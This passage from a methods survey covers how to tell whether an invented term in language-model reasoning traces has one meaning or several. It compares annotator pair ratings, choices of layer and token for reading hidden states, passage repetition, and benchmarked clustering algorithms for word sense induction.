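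The lack of a community also changes what counts as an established meaning. The nineteenth-century linguist Hermann Paul distinguished the conventional meaning that speakers share from the occasional meaning a word takes on in one utterance. According to Geeraerts, the clearest sign that an occasional meaning has become conventional is that people understand it without special clues. For an invented term, the nearest equivalent is consistent use across separate runs of the model. "Seat" works like a convention in the card-puzzle traces if many of them use it with the same meaning without first establishing that meaning. Otherwise, pooling the traces may create a range of meanings that no single trace contains.

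Pair ratings seem the most useful of these methods, as readers need only the two passages and no list of senses. Thirty occurrences make 435 pairs, a manageable number for a few annotators. They should also be able to answer "can't tell", because someone who doesn't understand a passage may otherwise choose 3. Mixing in pairs for *crane* and *thing* would show how the same annotators rate words whose status is known. Together with the definition check, the ratings could distinguish four cases:

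| Case | Ratings of pairs | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Several tight senses, like *crane* | Mostly 1 and 5, with the 5s inside separate groups | Each group needs its own |
| One tight sense, like *aunt* | Mostly 4 and 5 | One precise definition fits new passages |
| One diffuse sense, like *like* | Many in the middle, with chains of similar uses linking very different ones | One broad definition fits new passages, and no division into narrower ones works better |
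| No stable meaning | Many "can't tell" answers, or annotators who contradict one another | None helps with new passages |

If passages that use "Redwood" fell into three groups, with high ratings within each group and low ratings between them, that would favour three narrow senses over one vague sense. The annotators would have to ignore the topic as far as they can, since two passages about deception tests may look alike even if "Redwood" names an organisation in one and a dataset in the other.

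Hidden states can be a separate source of evidence. Geeraerts compares three ways of studying meaning: experiments on how people understand words, records of what the words refer to, and statistics on the contexts in which they occur. He warns that their results may differ because they may not measure the same thing. Clustering activations is closest to the statistics on contexts. If it finds two clusters where readers rate every pair as nearly identical, the clusters may reflect a difference that readers miss, or they may reflect two kinds of task, as with the restaurant and the butcher. Rereading the passages alongside the task records is a reasonable first step in finding out which.

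## Experiments on which layer and which token to read

A model with 32 layers computes 32 hidden-state vectors for every token, so each occurrence of a three-token term has 96, and the surrounding tokens have more. Clustering needs one vector per occurrence. Most of the evidence about which one to choose comes from ordinary words, because researchers can check the results against known senses.

### The best layer differs between models

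*Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (Abdine, Kamal Eddine and colleagues, 2022) scored every layer of several bidirectional models on two standard tests, SemEval-2010 and SemEval-2013. The researchers extracted a word's vector from each test sentence, clustered the vectors and compared the clusters with the annotators' senses. The score combines two measures of agreement and has a maximum of 100.

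They had first borrowed their layers from BERTScore, a tool for grading machine translations, whose developers had listed the layer that worked best for that task in each model. Other layers turned out to be better for word senses. These are the SemEval-2010 scores with seven clusters per word:

| Model | Borrowed layer | Score | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 17 | 51.71 | 10 | 54.50 |
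| BERT-large | 18 | 51.14 | 21 | 52.17 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 40 | 51.95 | 32 | 58.35 |

On SemEval-2013 the best layers were 9, 20 and 33, so each model's best layer barely changed between the two tests. It varied much more between models. RoBERTa-large and BERT-large both have 24 layers and a similar design, but their best layers were 11 apart on each test. An analyst therefore can't assume that the best layer in one model will work in another.

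The choice of layer can also matter more than the method. Abdine and colleagues mainly proposed training a small extra network for each word to improve its vectors before clustering. For DeBERTa at layer 40, this left the score almost unchanged at 51.93, while simply switching to layer 32 added more than six points. The scores at the best layers are slightly inflated, though, because the researchers needed the labels to find those layers.

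In causal models, senses often separate best at a lower layer. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 on deciding whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The answer was "same" if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors was above a threshold set on separate examples. Accuracy peaked at layer 11 of 32 and then declined, whereas BERT-large did best at layer 22 of 24. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. BERT is trained to restore a missing word, so even its upper layers concern the word at that position. Llama 2 is trained to predict the next token, so its upper layers are more about what comes next.

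Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared 21 models on words with two unrelated meanings, using ten sentences for each meaning. Their disambiguation score is

$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

where $S_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between uses with the same meaning and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average between uses with different meanings. Each $B$ is the corresponding average for randomly chosen words from the same sentences. Similarity is 90 degrees minus the angle between two vectors. $D$ is high when uses with the same meaning lie close together and uses with different meanings lie further apart.

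On English words, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest at layer 6 of 32 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 8 of 28, but GPT-2 XL scored highest at the last of its 48 layers. The best layer also depended on the language, since Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on Chinese words at layer 24. Ma and colleagues conclude that no depth is best for all models.

Reading a layer that is off by just a few can make senses much harder to separate. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a score for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, where lower means the senses are better separated. The score is 0.41 at layer 5, 0.26 at layer 10 and 0.46 at layer 15.

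### Senses that move closer together in late layers

Two uses of a word can have similar vectors in the upper layers and still lead the model to predict different next tokens. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences that give it different meanings. In Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the three causal models they studied, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42. But the next-token predictions differed most in the late layers.

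The researchers then took the word's hidden state from one sentence, inserted it into the other and let the model continue. When they did this in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the state came from. So the late states still contained the distinction, although cosine distance showed less of it.

The choice of sentences may explain part of this pattern. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs that led to clearly different predictions, which favours a large difference at the end of the network. One of their example pairs for the swap experiment, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is also puzzling because the sentences are identical up to *bank*. A causal model therefore computes the same state for *bank* in both, and swapping the states changes nothing. The strong average effects presumably come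 from pairs that differ before the ambiguous word.

*Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) supports the general point with a different method. In two recent open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, the distance between two hidden states poorly predicted the effect of replacing one with the other. So even if a term's activations form a single cluster in the late layers, the model may still be using the term in two ways.

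### Choosing a layer without labelled senses

An invented term has no labelled senses, so researchers can't use it to evaluate the layers directly. Choosing the layer with the neatest clusters is unreliable because those clusters may follow grammar or topic instead of sense. For example, *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found that a word's part of speech affects its hidden states more in deeper layers. "Score" as a noun and "score" as a verb might therefore form two clean clusters in a deep layer, even if a model uses both for the same idea.

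A better method is to calibrate on ordinary words from the same traces. The analyst picks some words with two clear uses, such as *function* for a piece of code and for a purpose, and labels a few dozen occurrences of each by hand. The analyst then computes $D$ at every layer, finds the layer that best separates these uses, and uses it for the invented term. The analyst has to choose the layer before anyone looks at the invented term's clusters, or may choose the one that gives the expected answer.

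The calibration words should resemble the term in part of speech, number of tokens and position in the trace. Ma and colleagues found that models separate a noun use from a verb use more easily than two noun uses, so noun–verb pairs would make the task look too easy. Whether a word's meanings are related matters less, because Scott and colleagues found the same rise and fall across the layers for words with unrelated meanings, such as *bank*, and for words like *mouse*, whose newer meaning grew out of the older one.

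$D$ requires someone to sort the calibration uses into senses first, which is awkward for a word whose meaning varies continuously. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) uses human ratings instead. For each layer, it measures how much of the variation in people's relatedness ratings is explained by the distances between the word's vectors. An analyst could do the same with the pair ratings that linguists use for graded meanings. If the ratings are for the invented term itself, the analyst should use some of them to choose the layer and keep the rest to check the clusters.

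Some measures of a layer's quality need no labels or ratings. But Marques and colleagues point out that the evidence for a prominent set of these, from Skean and colleagues (2025), comes only from general benchmarks, not from ambiguous words specifically.

Instead of picking one layer, one can require the result to hold over a band of layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested how well simple linear models could recover 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from each layer of ten language models. One of these was gpt-oss-20b, whose open model family may be a good place to look for invented terms. With vectors from words in context, large parts of the network kept 80–90% of the best layer's performance. The final layer was never the best for any property, and in the causal models, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth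 of the network.

A band from about 20% to 60% of the depth would therefore include useful layers in many causal models and leave out the weakest. It could still be too wide for some. In Qwen3-32B, performance peaked in the middle and dropped steeply on both sides, so a real distinction might be visible in only a few layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff also averaged each word over 50 sentences in their main contextual method, so their results show where a model represents a word's general meaning, which may not be where it separates the word's uses.

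The analyst clusters the term's occurrences at several layers in the band and compares the groupings, for instance with the adjusted Rand index. Agreement between neighbouring layers is weak evidence because each layer only adds to the vector from the layer below. Agreement between layers at 20% and 60% of the depth is more convincing evidence that the grouping is stable, though a stable grouping can still follow topic or grammar rather than sense.

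The two methods work well together, with calibration setting the centre of the band. Calibration is worth the effort because, according to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), layers do not progress smoothly from representing a word's form to representing its meaning. In some middle layers, errors due to surface wording were most frequent even though it was harder to recover which token the model had read.

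### Why the state at the term leaves out what follows

A causal model's state for a word contains nothing about the text after it, at any layer. Each layer computes that state from the previous layer's vectors for the word and the tokens before it, and those vectors also contain nothing from later in the text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, *bank* has the same state in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money".

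This limitation affected verbs the most. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama 2's accuracy was 58.7% on verbs and 66.8% on nouns. Verbs probably need more context than nouns, and more of the tested verbs had no preceding context because they came first in their sentence (19%, compared with 14% of the nouns).

The problem is less serious in a reasoning trace, where a long text usually comes before the term. More importantly, the model had not yet written the later text when it produced the term, so the state at the term is the right one for studying how the model distinguished its uses as it wrote. In GPT-5's "ensure marinade" passage, the note about calling gpt-3.5-turbo comes after the term. The state at "marinade" can't include that note, though it might include information that made the model likely to write it. A reader who wants to know what the whole passage implies about the term's meaning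 needs another vector.

### Terms that take up several tokens

In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B splits *corkscrew* into three pieces, "c", "orks" and "crew", and the hidden state of the last piece represents the word. Using the last piece's input vector would be a mistake, because it depends on "crew" alone. By layer 20, the vector also depends on the other two pieces and all the preceding text.

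*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the last token of a multi-token word draws heavily on the word's earlier tokens in layers 1 and 2, and less in later layers. When the researchers moved the last token's hidden state into a different prompt, the model interpreted it as the whole word.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used two-piece words to find which component of Llama 2 brings information about the first piece to the second. The researchers copied the output of a single component at the second piece from one run into another. The attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the runs, more than any other component. On a measure that also works for ordinary phrases, the effect was 51% for split words but only 6% for pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". So the model combines the pieces of a word differently from neighbouring words.

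These experiments used real words. According to *From Tokens to Words*, the model combines a word's tokens and then retrieves the whole word from a kind of internal dictionary. An invented term presumably has no entry there, unless the model used it often enough in training to form one. The vector at the term's last token would still draw on the earlier tokens and the context, but it may take more layers to become useful.

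The main alternative is to average the vectors of all the pieces, as Abdine, Liu, Ma and their colleagues did. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for combining them. A simple classifier could identify classes of drugs almost perfectly from the summed vectors of a drug group's name, but did much worse with any single token. However, drug groups' names are spelled differently, and the summed vectors give the classifier more information about the spelling. Most of that advantage disappears with an invented term, because every occurrence is spelled the same way.

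The average also includes the term's first token, whose state the model computed before it had read the rest of the term. For "Dg", DeepSeek V3.2's two-token abbreviation of "Dog", the first token could be the start of many other words. The last token, read from a layer above the first few, therefore seems the better default. None of these experiments compares the two options on the senses of a single word, so repeating the clustering with the average is sensible. Variants such as plurals and capitalised forms need a separate check because they may be split into different tokens.

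### Tokens before and after the term

Liu and colleagues compared several ways to read the same word in their same-or-different test. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 80%.

| What the researchers read | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word itself | 11 | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, the word in a second copy of the sentence | 8 | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, the colon at the end of a request for a one-word definition | 21 | 72.7% |
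| BERT-large, the word itself | 22 | 71.0% |

The researchers got the best results by giving the model the sentence followed by a phrase like "'bank' means in one word:" and reading the state at the colon, where the model is about to answer. For an invented term, this has the same weakness as asking for a definition, because the answer may be a guess.

Other later tokens, such as the full stop at the end of the sentence, can be read without adding a question. Their states can draw on everything up to that point, but they mainly serve to predict what comes next, and the term may contribute little to them. Irrelevant text also distorts them easily. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences by the state of their last token, which worked well on clean examples but poorly when one random token was added to the end of every sentence.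 *Causal2Vec* (2025) likewise found that the last token's state is very sensitive to irrelevant text in long passages. This is a serious drawback for reasoning traces, which often change direction suddenly.

The token just before the term is more interesting, because the model predicted the term from its state. In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) compared this state with the state at the word itself in a 24-layer version of GPT-2. They averaged each state over up to 500 sentences per word, then checked whether words that people rate as related had similar vectors. On one large set of ratings, the best correlation was 0.73 for the state at the word and 0.41 for the state before it. The state before the word was usually most informative at layer 23, and the state at the word between layers 2 and 8.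 This fits the idea that the upper layers mostly represent the next token.

The final-layer state at the token before the term gives the probability of each possible next token. If "readers" was a likely alternative to "watchers" in some traces and "graders" was in others, that would be good evidence that the term has two uses, and the alternatives would suggest what those uses are.

The state at the token before the term also reflects that token. If some traces contain "to watchers" and others "the watchers", the clusters may only separate *to* from *the*. When a term spans several tokens, the state before it is used to predict only the first one.

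Liu and colleagues also tested the token before the word, and its accuracy rose steadily through the layers until it was comparable to the word's own. But they read that token in a second copy of the sentence, when the model had already seen the word in the first copy, so the result doesn't show how well the model could anticipate a word it had not yet written.

### Reading the passage twice

Repeating a passage gets around the causal limit without changing the model, because each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, including the text that follows the term.

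Springer and colleagues checked that models use this information. They wrote sets of three sentences with the same first half: an original, one whose second half paraphrased the original's, and one whose second half meant something different. In a single copy, the vectors for the shared first half are identical in all three sentences. The researchers gave Mistral-7B each sentence twice in a row and averaged only the vectors for the first half of the second copy. By this average, the original was usually closer to the paraphrase than to the third sentence. The information separating them must have come from the second halves, which the model had already processed in the first copy.

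In Liu and colleagues' word-sense test, repetition also raised accuracy, from 58.7% to 65.6% on verbs and from 66.8% to 72.7% on nouns.

More copies might help further. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, divide attention into blocks, each covering the connections from one copy to itself or to an earlier copy. With $k$ copies, the share of blocks in which every token can draw on the whole sentence is

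$$\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

which is one third for two copies and two thirds for five. In seven models, the best average results on tasks such as finding names in text came with between two and eight extra copies. But the researchers trained the models further on these tasks, and they argue that a model needs such training to make full use of the repetition. Further training would also change the vectors that an analyst wants to study. One extra copy and no training is the better choice for an invented term.

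Repeating a whole reasoning trace can take a lot of compute, but repeating only the term is not enough. *PARTREP* (2026), which describes a method for repeating selected parts of a prompt, notes that isolated tokens can lose the context needed to interpret them. Its method can also repeat the whole word or a window of text around it. For an invented term, a reasonable window is the paragraph, with the second copy placed directly after the first. If the copy came at the end of the trace, the model would already have processed every later use of the term, which could make the occurrences from one trace look more alike than they are.

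The activations in the second copy also reflect the text after the term, so they may differ from the model's state when it wrote the term. If two clusters appear in both copies, the model probably had the distinction available as it wrote. If they appear only in the second copy, the difference comes from the later text, which may reveal a distinction that the first state did not show clearly or may just be about different topics.

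### Keeping the text before the term

The analyst needs to keep all the text before the term, including the system instructions and the task. If the only sign that "watchers" are people is a remark 2,000 tokens earlier, an analyst who keeps only the sentence has no reason to separate this use from one about a grading program.

The surrounding text can change which layer looks best. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to pick related words from lists and compared the choices with the similarities between the words' hidden states. The match was closest at about 30% of the network's depth when the researchers took the states from a short prompt such as "What is the meaning of the word", but at about 72% when they averaged the states over 50 natural sentences. An analyst should therefore choose the layer by testing it on words in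 full traces, since a layer that works for short prompts may not work for traces.

It is safest to save the model's original token sequence as well as the text, because a model can split a word differently from the way its tokenizer would, and retokenizing the text would then give a different input. If a trace is too long to process in full, the analyst can keep the same amount of preceding text for every occurrence and compare a sample with the full-length versions. This does not remove the effect of position, because a word's vector can also change during a trace.

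### Reading a closed model's text with an open model

Outsiders can't record the hidden states of o3 or GPT-5, but they can give the published extracts to an open model and cluster its states instead. However, the open model has not had the training that may have given "marinade" a special meaning in GPT-5. It can only use the context and the word's ordinary meaning.

Different models agree fairly well on how similar ordinary words are to each other. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the similarities between 5,000 common nouns in each model with the average of the other seven models. The correlation was 0.74 overall, but only about half of a word's nearest neighbours were the same. The correlation dropped to 0.57 with vectors averaged over natural sentences, which are closer to the text of a trace than the short prompts are. Agreement on an invented term would probably be lower still. These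 figures also compare different words rather than different uses of one word.

The change of model does the most harm at the token before the term. In the original model, the state at that token led to the term, but an open model may have been about to predict something else. Derby and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared GPT-2 with an older type of network. The older network, which had been trained on the sentences in the experiment, predicted them better, and its states before each word matched human similarity ratings better on most tests. The two networks also differ in design, so better prediction may not be the only reason.

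If several open models separate the same two groups of "Redwood" passages, the text must contain some difference between them, and a reader can look for it. If they find only one group, that is weak evidence about the original model, which may have learned a distinction that the text doesn't show.

Researchers could measure the size of this gap with an open model that has invented a term. They could cluster the term's occurrences using that model's states, then using the states of an earlier checkpoint and of an unrelated model. A split that appeared only in the states of the model that wrote the text would probably depend on something that model had learned in training.

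## Benchmark tests of clustering methods

Once each occurrence has a vector, the analyst needs an algorithm to group the vectors. Every algorithm is built on assumptions about what a cluster looks like. Researchers have tested how well those assumptions suit ordinary words whose senses annotators have labelled.

### Algorithms that group vectors

K-means is the simplest of the common methods. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance

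$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of occurrence $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. The result can depend on the starting centres, so it is usual to run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the smallest total.

K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in size, but a word's senses are often very unequal in frequency, as with *handbag*. With $k = 2$, k-means may split the ordinary sense between the two clusters and leave the rare uses mixed in with it.

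Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up. Each occurrence starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under average linkage, the distance between clusters $A$ and $B$ is the average over all pairs with one member in each:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} d(a,b)$$

Here $d(a,b)$ is often the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity. Merging stops at a chosen number of clusters or when the two closest clusters are further apart than a threshold. Abdine and colleagues illustrate the method by sorting vectors of *bank* from 3,000 Wikipedia sentences into five clusters. The method gives the same result every time and doesn't assume that clusters are round or equal in size, but it can't undo an early merge.

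The linkage rule can affect whether a diffuse sense stays in one cluster. Single linkage compares clusters only by their closest pair of points, so it would keep together a chain of small steps, like the one from "blondes" to "marshmallows" in Cruse's example of *like*. Average linkage may split the same chain somewhere in the middle, even though it has no gap.

Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, compared agglomerative clustering and k-means on BERT vectors for 1,560 English nouns. Agglomerative clustering scored 0.77 and k-means 0.61 on the B-cubed F-score, which measures agreement with labelled senses and has a maximum of 1. Average linkage did best among the linkage rules they tried. They attribute the lower k-means score to the algorithm's assumption that clusters are round. But k-means also had to find three clusters for every noun, while agglomerative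 clustering used a threshold that adapted to each noun's distances, which probably explains some of the difference.

Density-based methods find regions where points are packed more closely than in the surrounding space. The most popular one, HDBSCAN, examines many density levels and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters, and the algorithm labels points outside any dense region as noise. The noise label is attractive for an invented term because a few one-off uses needn't distort the main groups.

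The results can, however, depend heavily on the settings. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) clustered sets of 20,000 word vectors, and raising the minimum cluster size from 50 to 100 caused the algorithm to label every vector from one system, GloVe, as noise. Those vectors represent different words rather than uses of one word, but a sample of thirty occurrences gives the algorithm even less information about density. A method may also produce neat clusters by discarding half the occurrences, so *Influence of various text embeddings on clustering performance in NLP* (2023) advises counting the outliers before comparing methods.

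Graph clustering treats each occurrence as a node and joins similar occurrences with weighted links. Ustalov and colleagues describe several algorithms for this. In one of them, Chinese Whispers, each node starts with its own label and repeatedly takes the label with the most support among its neighbours. Markov clustering simulates random walks through the graph, which tend to stay inside densely connected groups. Neither algorithm needs a preset number of clusters, but the analyst still has to decide which links to keep and how to weight them.

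Human ratings can also supply the links. For the Russian benchmark *RuDSI*, Aksenova, Gavrishina and colleagues (2022) rated pairs of sentences from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical in meaning), with 35 sentences for each of 24 nouns. They subtracted 2.5 from each rating, so that 1 and 2 became negative and 3 and 4 positive. They then used correlation clustering to look for groups with as few negative links inside them and as few positive links between them as possible.

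The clusters depended heavily on the threshold, which was originally 2.5. Lowering it to 1.5 merged most uses of a word into one cluster, and raising it to 3.5 produced an average of more than six single-sentence clusters per word. The adjusted Rand indices between these groupings and the original were only 0.12 and 0.27, where 1 means identical groupings. An analyst who collects pair ratings for an invented term can use this algorithm but should report the result at more than one threshold.

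### Soft membership

The methods above usually put each occurrence in exactly one cluster, which doesn't suit every sentence. "Bass scales are the worst" could be about music or fish. A Gaussian mixture model gives each occurrence a degree of membership in every cluster. It assumes that each cluster is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the data. The membership of occurrence $i$ in cluster $k$ is

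$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, N(x_i;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, N(x_i;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}$$

where $N$ is the height of the cloud at $x_i$. The algorithm alternates between computing the memberships and re-estimating the centres, spreads and shares.

This version has one spread per cluster, so the clouds are round. If the vectors had 4,096 dimensions, a cloud that could stretch in any direction would need over eight million numbers to describe its shape, far too many to estimate from a few dozen occurrences. Small differences in distance also add up over so many dimensions, so memberships tend to come out very close to 0 or 1, and an occurrence roughly between two senses may seem to belong firmly to one of them. Reducing the vectors to a few dimensions first makes the memberships more informative, but it may discard the difference between the senses.

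In *Verb Sense Clustering using Contextualized Word Representations for Semantic Frame Induction*, Yamada, Sasano and Takeda (2021) separated uses of verbs such as *support*, which can mean backing a person or confirming a hypothesis. They fitted round clusters from five random starts and set the number of clusters in advance. On one of their two datasets, the clusters matched the labels for 76.9% of sentences with BERT-large and 66.6% with GPT-2, the only strictly causal model in the comparison. A baseline that put all of a verb's sentences in one cluster matched 57.8%.

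GPT-2 may have done worse because a verb's object usually comes after it, and a causal model processes the verb without seeing later words. The bidirectional results therefore probably overstate how well a causal model would do. The test was also easier than real use, since every verb had at least two meanings with 20 or more sentences each.

Related meanings were harder to separate. Among verbs with exactly two meanings, BERT-large matched 82.6% of sentences when the dataset's designers recorded no relation between the meanings and 71.3% when they recorded one. For *fire*, it separated dismissing an employee from shooting, but not shooting a bullet from using a gun.

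### Clustering by predicted substitutes

Another approach replaces each hidden state with a list of words that could take the target's place. Occurrences with the same sense should have similar substitutes, and a person can read the lists.

Predicting a word from its context alone often gives poor substitutes. In *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns*, Amrami and Goldberg (2018) give the example "the doctor recommends *oranges* for your health", where "running" would fit just as well. They kept the word and asked a language model to continue "the doctor recommends oranges and", because "and" usually joins things of the same kind. For "I liked the sound of the harpsichord", this changed a left-to-right model's top predictions from "idea", "fact" and "article" to "feel", "felt", "thought" and "smell". The new list is closer to the sense of *sound*, although the model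 seems to have sometimes predicted a new verb after "and", as with "felt" and "thought".

They used a left-to-right and a right-to-left model to draw 20 small random samples of substitutes for each occurrence, and reduced inflected forms to their dictionary forms. They then gave less weight to substitutes that appeared in many samples and grouped the samples by average linkage with cosine distance. An occurrence's membership in a cluster is the fraction of its samples that fall there, so an occurrence with 15 samples in one cluster and 5 in another has memberships of 0.75 and 0.25. This method lets an occurrence belong to several clusters without requiring the clusters to be normally distributed.

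In *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction*, Amrami and Goldberg (2019) switched to BERT and a new pattern, as in "my dogs (or even ___) are brown". The combined score on SemEval-2013 rose from 25.4 to 37.0. They also labelled each cluster with the ten substitutes most strongly associated with it. The labels for one cluster of the verb *meet* included "convene", "group" and "crowd", which suggest a meeting of many people. The dictionary behind the benchmark doesn't distinguish this sense. When they read through the clusters, the faults they found most often were splitting one sense, merging several, and relying on substitutes that shared only the topic.

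Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, clustered the substitutes themselves. BERT predicts five for each occurrence of a word. Each substitute becomes a node, and the link $W(u,v)$ between two substitutes counts the occurrences for which BERT predicted both. The Louvain algorithm then looks for groups that maximise the modularity

$$Q = \sum_g \left[ \frac{L_g}{m} - \left( \frac{K_g}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

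The sum runs over the groups, $m$ is the total weight of all the links, and $L_g$ is the weight of the links inside group $g$. $K_g$ is the sum of the link weights at each member of the group, so a link between two members counts twice. The squared term is the share of the total weight we would expect inside the group if the same links were placed at random. $Q$ is therefore high when substitutes in a group occur together more often than by chance. Each occurrence joins the group that overlaps most with its five substitutes.

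The groups are easy to interpret. For *bass*, one contains "fish", "perch" and "shark", and another "tenor", "baritone" and "soprano". The method can also find senses specific to one field. In biomedical abstracts, *race* had a group with "pcr", "clone" and "sequence", which corresponds to a laboratory technique abbreviated RACE.

Eyal and colleagues tested the method on 20 ambiguous words, with 100 Wikipedia passages for each. Annotators labelled the passages without seeing the clusters and later named each cluster. The method scored 87.5 on F1, against 49.7 for always choosing the most common sense. It found 7.25 clusters per word on average, of which the annotators merged 2.25 because they had the same meaning. But the method needs a lot of data. It induced senses from up to 1,000 occurrences of a word. When Liétard and colleagues applied it to nouns with about 34 occurrences on average,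 it scored 0.46, well below ordinary agglomerative clustering.

For an invented term, an analyst could cut the trace just after the term, add "and", and record what the model predicts next. For one group of "watchers" occurrences, the model might predict "readers, reviewers, humans", and for another, "graders, scripts, tests". If it predicted "sauce, seasoning, glaze" for "marinade", it would be treating the term as the ordinary word. Eyal and colleagues handle only words that are a single token for BERT, but here the term can have any number of tokens because it is already in the text. To get substitutes of several tokens, the analyst would have to sample short continuations.

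The model predicts the labels in an altered context, so they share some of the weakness of a definition. They are a little more trustworthy because the prompt doesn't ask what the term means and each group's label depends on many occurrences. The alternatives at the token just before the term don't require changing the text, so a label is more convincing if both lists point to the same uses.

A practical plan is to cluster the hidden states and use the substitutes only to describe the clusters. This avoids building a substitute graph from a few dozen occurrences. It also gives a partial check, because two clusters with the same substitutes may differ in topic or position rather than meaning.

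### Clustering within and across words

Liétard and colleagues also tested whether other words can help separate the senses of one word. Their method first clusters the occurrences of each noun separately and averages the vectors in each cluster. It then clusters these averages across the whole vocabulary, so one sense of *trial* can be grouped with *test*. If two clusters of the same noun end up in the same larger cluster, they are merged, which corrects some unnecessary splits.

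With agglomerative clustering at both steps, the score for word senses rose from 0.77 to 0.80. The rank correlation between the number of clusters and the number of labelled senses also rose, from 0.04 to 0.46. Clustering all the occurrences in a single step also scored 0.80, so the benefit seems to come from the other words, while the first step mainly saves computation.

If a model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" for one idea, this could help by joining the clusters of the three words. An invented term might also join an ordinary word, which would give the term a readable label. But words that join aren't necessarily synonyms. Liétard and colleagues inspected 50 clusters that contained two nouns and found that 66% held synonyms or near-synonyms, 26% held words that were only related, like "man" and "woman", and 8% held words with no clear relation.

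### The one-cluster baseline

These results compare clustering methods with one another, mostly on words chosen because they have several senses. Mosolova and colleagues used a more natural selection of words and tested whether the methods do better than putting all of a word's occurrences in one cluster.

Older benchmarks over-represent ambiguous words because a word with one sense seems too easy to include. SemEval-2010 has 100 words with 3.79 senses on average. Such benchmarks don't test whether a system can identify which words are ambiguous, and they give its designers little reason to stop it from splitting one sense into several clusters. Sketch Engine's newer benchmark, *CoNLL-2025*, drops the fixed list of senses but still focuses on about 25 ambiguous words per language, with at least 1,500 contexts each.

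Mosolova and colleagues built their dataset from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which each content word is labelled with its dictionary sense. They drew nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from those that occur at least twice, and kept all their occurrences. The development set, which they used to choose settings, has 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 words. The test set is about the same size and has different words. In both sets, words have about 1.9 senses on average and between two and several hundred occurrences.

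They scored the results with the B-cubed F-score. For occurrence $i$, let $C_i$ be its cluster and $S_i$ the set of occurrences with the same labelled sense. With $n$ occurrences,

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|C_i \cap S_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|C_i \cap S_i|}{|S_i|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is high when clusters don't mix senses, and recall $R$ is high when each sense stays in one cluster. Mosolova and colleagues chose this score because it meets four requirements that other common scores meet only in part. For example, it penalises many small errors in small clusters more than one small error in a large cluster.

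Suppose a term has 30 occurrences, 24 with one sense and 6 with another. Putting all 30 in one cluster gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.68, so $F$ is 0.81. Suppose an algorithm instead puts the 6 in their own cluster but splits the 24 evenly between two others. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6, and $F$ falls to 0.75. The algorithm has found a real distinction that the single cluster misses, yet it scores lower because it also split the main sense. It is therefore hard to outscore a single cluster when most words have one dominant sense.

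These are the scores on the development set, out of 100:

| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per word | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, the best earlier system | 68.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| BERT-large vectors, average linkage | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| BERT substitutes | 65.2 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o, asked to sort the sentences | 63.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 66.9 |
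| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to sort the sentences | 68.7 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Every occurrence in its own cluster | 25.5 | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

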